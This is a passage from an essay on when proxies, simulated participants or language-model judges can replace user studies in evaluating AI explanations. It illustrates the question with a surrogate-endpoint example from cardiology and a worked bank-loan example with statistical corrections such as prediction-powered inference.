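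A surrogate has to correlate with the outcome, but that isn't enough. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave one of these drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to treatment. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

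The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice required that a test for an effect of Z on S also be a valid test for an effect of Z on T. In practice, this means that S must predict T, and that Z must make no further difference to T once we know S:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Heartbeat steadiness can replace survival as the measure of a drug's effect only if patients with equally steady heartbeats have the same chance of survival whether or not they took the drug. Encainide and flecainide failed this requirement because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

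In the loan case, Z is the kind of letter, S is the computed cost of the plan in it, and T is whether the applicant obtains credit. Applicants whose plans have the same cost should then have the same chance of obtaining credit, whichever letter they received. The invented figures below show how this can fail. The bank sends its old letter to 100 refused applicants and a new one to another 100.

| | Old letter | New letter |
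|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a low-cost plan | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, how many obtain credit | 30 (60%) | 32 (40%) |
| Applicants with a high-cost plan | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, how many obtain credit | 15 (30%) | 4 (20%) |
| All who obtain credit | 45 | 36 |

With either letter, applicants with a low-cost plan are twice as likely to get a loan as the others, so cost correlates with the outcome, as the bank hoped. The new letter gives many more people a low-cost plan, yet nine fewer people get a loan. The new software might find lower-cost plans by choosing ones that barely meet the approval threshold, so that a slightly higher card balance or a small update to the model is enough to make them fail. If Prentice's criterion had held, with success rates of 60% for low-cost plans and 30% for the others under both letters, the new letter would have led to 54 loans.

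To check the criterion, the bank needs to know the outcome for at least two kinds of letter, which is the information it hoped to avoid collecting. The result may also not hold for a third kind of letter that works differently, just as a surrogate that is reliable for one drug may be unreliable for another.

### Five conditions for a substitute

The medical experience and the evidence on explanations suggest that a proxy can replace a user study if five conditions hold:

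1. Evaluators know what users need and can write it down.
2. Users share that need, or someone has measured how they differ.
3. Someone has checked the proxy against the target outcome for this type of explanation, these users and this task.
4. The decision is coarse.
5. Nobody has optimised the explanations to score well on the proxy.

An evaluator can misidentify what a user needs from an explanation. If the bank records the need as "obtain the loan by one's own actions", calculating the cost of those actions will not reveal that the 60-year-old applicant instead wants grounds for a complaint.

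A single set of cost weights rarely meets the second condition, because some applicants can work overtime and others can't. Personal weights worked better in the interviews by Choudhury and colleagues, but only because the researchers had measured the differences first.

The result of a check on one task may not hold for another. People's preferences reversed between tasks in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, and correlations changed sign between datasets in Liedeker and colleagues' study. To learn how far such checks carry over, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a matrix with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, in which each cell records how well people did the task with that method. An algorithm could then predict the empty cells from the filled ones. They guessed that tasks would be similar if their users had similar expertise and time, and if both groups wanted to understand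 a single decision rather than the whole model. But each result used to make the predictions requires a study in a real application, which they admitted would be expensive.

A decision is coarse if only a large error could change it. No plausible error in the weight for debt would make becoming younger the best plan, but changing the income weight from 3 to 0.8 reversed the order of Plans A and B. Simulated users are especially risky for close decisions because they can produce differences that don't exist in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But for effects that had not been significant in people, the models produced a significant result up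 to 83% of the time. A bank that uses such a simulator to choose between two equally good letters may well wrongly conclude that one is better.

Optimisation makes even a fairly accurate proxy misleading. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 1, and the computed costs contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If software picks the plan with the lowest computed cost, that cost will be about 0.25 on average. The bank would think it had cut the cost by three quarters, when the software had only found the largest underestimate. To catch this, the bank has to score the chosen plan with a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, or ask some applicants about the plan.

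### The most an explanation could add

Sometimes neither a proxy nor a user study is worthwhile because no explanation could help much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could help. They describe a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state and the payoff for each combination of action and state. Their ideal decision-maker knows the probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

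The calculation compares two averages. R_∅ is the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff when she knows nothing about the individual case, and R_X is her expected payoff when she knows its features, X. The difference is the value of the information in the case:

Δ = R_X − R_∅

In Guo and colleagues' main example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds the disease, 0 if it finds none, and 0.5 if the doctor does no biopsy. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated Δ at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline R_∅. However good the explanation, no doctor with the same information could improve on the baseline by more than this on average.

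The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation, because software computes it from the features and the model's prediction, and with both she could work out everything in it herself. If she has all of the model's inputs, even the prediction adds nothing. An explanation can therefore only help people who don't use all the information in the features, which in practice includes all doctors and loan officers.

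Δ therefore depends on the decision and the data, not on the explanation, so it can't show which of two formats is better. Guo and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would learn from the explanation alone. In the biopsy example, they find that explanations showing a similar past case score higher on this measure than LIME and SHAP, but warn that the order may differ in practice.

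The upper limit applies to people's performance but not to their improvement. Suppose R_∅ is 0.5 and R_X is 0.62, so Δ is 0.12, and doctors average 0.42 without an explanation and 0.58 with one. They improve by 0.16, which is more than Δ, because they start out worse than someone who never orders a biopsy. Telling them how common the disease is might help them as much.

Researchers can find out how much of the available information people already use by first recording their decisions without explanations. Guo and colleagues did this with data from two earlier experiments. In one, people were bad at spotting deceptive hotel reviews without help. Explanations made them 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate, but the 7-point gain came from heatmaps that highlighted random words, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those for the real explanations. So even when people have room to improve,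 an improvement doesn't prove that the explanation's content caused it.

In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's decisions already reflected, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues did their calculation after the study, but they argue that it would have predicted this result beforehand. If the possible gain is close to zero, an evaluator can skip the user study without needing a proxy, but a large possible gain is a reason to run the study.

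### Testing a simulator against human annotators

If there is room for improvement and the evaluator wants to use a language model in place of people, a statistical test can help to decide whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare a model with at least three human annotators, meaning people who label or rate items, on 50 to 100 items. Suppose three debt advisers and a language model each judge whether 100 plans are realistic. The test then has five steps:

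1. Leave out one adviser.
2. For each plan, see whether the model or the left-out adviser agrees better with the other two. The better one scores a win, and both score a win if they tie.
3. Calculate the model's share of wins, ρ_f, and the adviser's share, ρ_h.
4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for each adviser and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

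Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that, out of 100 plans, the model wins on 80 and the left-out adviser on 85, with 65 ties counted as wins for both. The model is slightly worse, but 0.80 is well above 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65, so it succeeds against this adviser. A model that passes is good enough for its price, but it may not be as good as an expert.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some kind of prompt. The results depended on what the annotators were judging. One dataset contained language models' replies offering emotional support to queer young people. All the models passed when judging how sensitive the replies were, but they all failed on four of the other nine qualities. Judging the difficult qualities often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the person's situation, and evaluating context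 requires similar judgments.

This test requires the same people to judge every item, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human answers for each item, replaces one answer with the model's and measures how much the agreement within the panels falls. By default, agreement may fall by up to a tenth of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall to no lower than 0.56. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each model.

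The permitted loss is too large when people hardly agree. When human agreement is 0.05, the permitted loss is 0.095, which exceeds the agreement itself. Omar and colleagues found that random answers could pass the test when agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below 0.2. If people agree as little about explanations, passing the test would mean very little. A model that follows the majority can also pass while misrepresenting a smaller group, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group that matters.

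Both tests measure agreement with annotators, not the target outcome. Applicants might not carry out a plan even if the advisers and the model all agree that it is realistic. The tests also assume that the annotators are trying to give the same answer, which is true when they are asked "Is this plan realistic for most people?" but not when they are asked "Would you do this?"

### Correcting simulated ratings with real ones

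Many researchers justify replacing people with simulated participants in a new study by showing that the simulations matched people in an earlier one. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic and argue that it can be useful for exploration but can't rule out systematic bias in the new study. For firmer conclusions, they recommend collecting some human data in the same study and using it to correct the simulation statistically.

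One such method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific measurements in general. Suppose a simulator uses the files of 1,000 refused applicants to rate a letter on their behalf, on a seven-point scale, and the average is 5.2. The bank also asks another 60 applicants for their own ratings, which average 4.1. The simulator's ratings for the same 60 people average 5.0, so it overestimates by 0.9. The corrected estimate subtracts this error from the large average:

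5.2 − (5.0 − 4.1) = 4.3

The result is higher than the 4.1 from real applicants because the simulator gave slightly lower ratings for the 60 than for the 1,000. This suggests the bank happened to ask people who liked the letter a little less than most.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, but the estimate is more precise only if the simulator is also fairly accurate about individuals. Let s_d be the standard deviation of the differences between simulated and real ratings, and s_f the standard deviation of the simulated ratings. With *n* paired cases and *N* simulated ones, the standard error is:

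√(s_d² / n + s_f² / N)

If the real and simulated ratings both have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of the 60 real ratings alone has a standard error of 1.5 / √60 ≈ 0.19. The table shows the effect of adding the bank's 1,000 simulated ratings.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Implied correlation between simulated and real ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
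| 1.45 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

If the standard deviation of the differences is 1.0, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 119 real applicants, so the bank needs 59 fewer interviews. If it is 1.8, the bank would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. The simulator improves precision only when the correlation between individual real and simulated ratings is above about 0.53. The test by Kenny and colleagues doesn't show whether language models reach this level, because it measured whether they ranked explanations correctly by their average results.

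More simulated ratings would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would lower the standard error in the best case only from 0.14 to 0.13, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 paired cases.

The bank can protect itself against a poor simulator by giving its predictions less weight. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a tuning parameter, λ, from 0 to 1, that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. In this example, the estimate becomes 4.1 + λ × (5.2 − 5.0). In the table's worst case, the best λ is about 0.26, which brings the standard error back to 0.19, so the simulator does no harm but doesn't help much.

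The method makes no assumptions about how the simulator works, but it requires the 60 applicants and the 1,000 to come from the same population. If the 60 are crowd workers, the bank gets a corrected estimate of what crowd workers think. The bank also can't use the 60 people's answers both to improve the simulator's prompt and to make the correction. The method here estimates an average rating, so to estimate how many applicants will obtain credit, the bank would have to follow the 60 until it knows whether they did.

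### Two stricter views

Some researchers think that no proxy should replace people. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that evaluations without people should only be an addition to human studies, since explainability is about humans by definition. *Large Language Models* (2024), which presents a framework for using such models in economics, makes a statistical version of this argument. Simulated answers can replace real ones without correction only if the simulator reproduces people's responses in the researcher's own experiment without error. Simulators have failed to do this in many experiments, and nobody can find out whether they will fail in a new one without asking some people. Simulated participants should therefore amplify human ones rather than fully replace them.

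The argument is strongest when applicants may have a need that the evaluator hasn't thought of, because neither a formula nor a simulator's score for the expected needs will reveal it. The argument shows that a proxy must rest on evidence about people, but it doesn't show that every use of the proxy requires new participants. Doctors don't repeat a clinical trial each time they take someone's blood pressure. A user study also couldn't change the answer to some questions, such as whether an applicant can become younger.

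Others insist that researchers establish whether an explanation is correct before any user sees it. Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for this. If an explanation looks unreasonable, either the model or the explanation method could be at fault, and a participant can't tell which. Some heatmaps meant to explain image classifiers closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier at all. People may find such a heatmap convincing because it outlines the right object. A researcher who starts with user studies may therefore select false explanations and then spend years improving them.

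This is a good reason to check correctness before any test that selects an explanation. The check is easy for counterfactuals but harder for explanations that rank inputs by importance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared versions of Shapley values and found that none was best on every metric. Different versions did better on the faithfulness test that removes important inputs than on a similar test that adds them back. Researchers who waited until correctness was fully settled might never get to the user study, but they can reject explanations that clearly misdescribe the model and test the rest. They can interview users about their needs before checking correctness, since the interviews don't require a finished explanation.

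### Three decisions

The five conditions lead to different answers for three decisions that a bank or a hospital might face.

| Condition | Filtering out impossible plans | Choosing between two feasible plans | Choosing an explanation format for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need is known | Yes, for applicants who want the loan | Yes | Only in part |
| Users share it, or someone has measured the differences | Mostly | Not without asking the applicant | No |
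| Someone has checked the proxy | To some extent | Yes, with poor results | No |
| The decision is coarse | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Nobody has optimised for the proxy | Yes, apart from loopholes | Often not | Depends on the method |

The bank doesn't need a user study to filter out impossible plans. General rules caught nearly all impossible changes in the Japanese car-loan experiment, and the bank can deal with the rest by letting applicants mark a change as impossible. The rules may still leave loopholes. A rule that age can only go up, for example, permits the advice to wait eight years, so the bank should add a time limit. Rules can also exclude plans that some applicants could have carried out. Applicants won't report these mistakes because they never see the excluded plans, so a debt adviser could check a sample of those plans from time to time.

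*Choosing between two feasible plans.* No proxy is good enough here. Weights set in advance predicted people's choices badly in the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, and the usual way of deriving weights from expert comparisons leaves a constant unspecified, whose value can reverse the ranking. A user study wouldn't settle the choice either, because the plan most participants prefer may be wrong for this applicant. It is simpler to put both plans in the letter and let her choose. The bank would need a user study to find out whether letters with two plans lead to more loans than letters with one.

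*Choosing an explanation format for clinicians.* Suppose a hospital wants to help doctors decide on biopsies, either with heatmaps on the X-rays or with similar past cases. It has to test both on doctors, because even doctors with the same role and task can want different things, and nobody has checked a proxy for this decision. The hospital can still make the study smaller and better by first calculating whether the X-rays contain enough information for any explanation to improve decisions, then removing heatmaps that fail basic tests of correctness. The study should include a group that sees random heatmaps, since these helped people almost as much as real ones in the experiment with hotel reviews.

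Simulated doctors could in principle reduce the number of real doctors a study needs. With the most favourable figures from the loan example, 24 real doctors and 1,000 simulated ones would give an average rating about as precise as one from 51 real doctors. But those figures assume a correlation of 0.78 between simulated and real ratings, and there is no evidence that language models predict individual doctors' ratings that well. Some of the models that Kenny and colleagues tested couldn't put three dashboards for healthcare professionals in the right order. The hospital would also need to correct the simulated doctors' biopsy decisions as well as their ratings, because a format that doctors like could still lead them to accept the model's mistakes.
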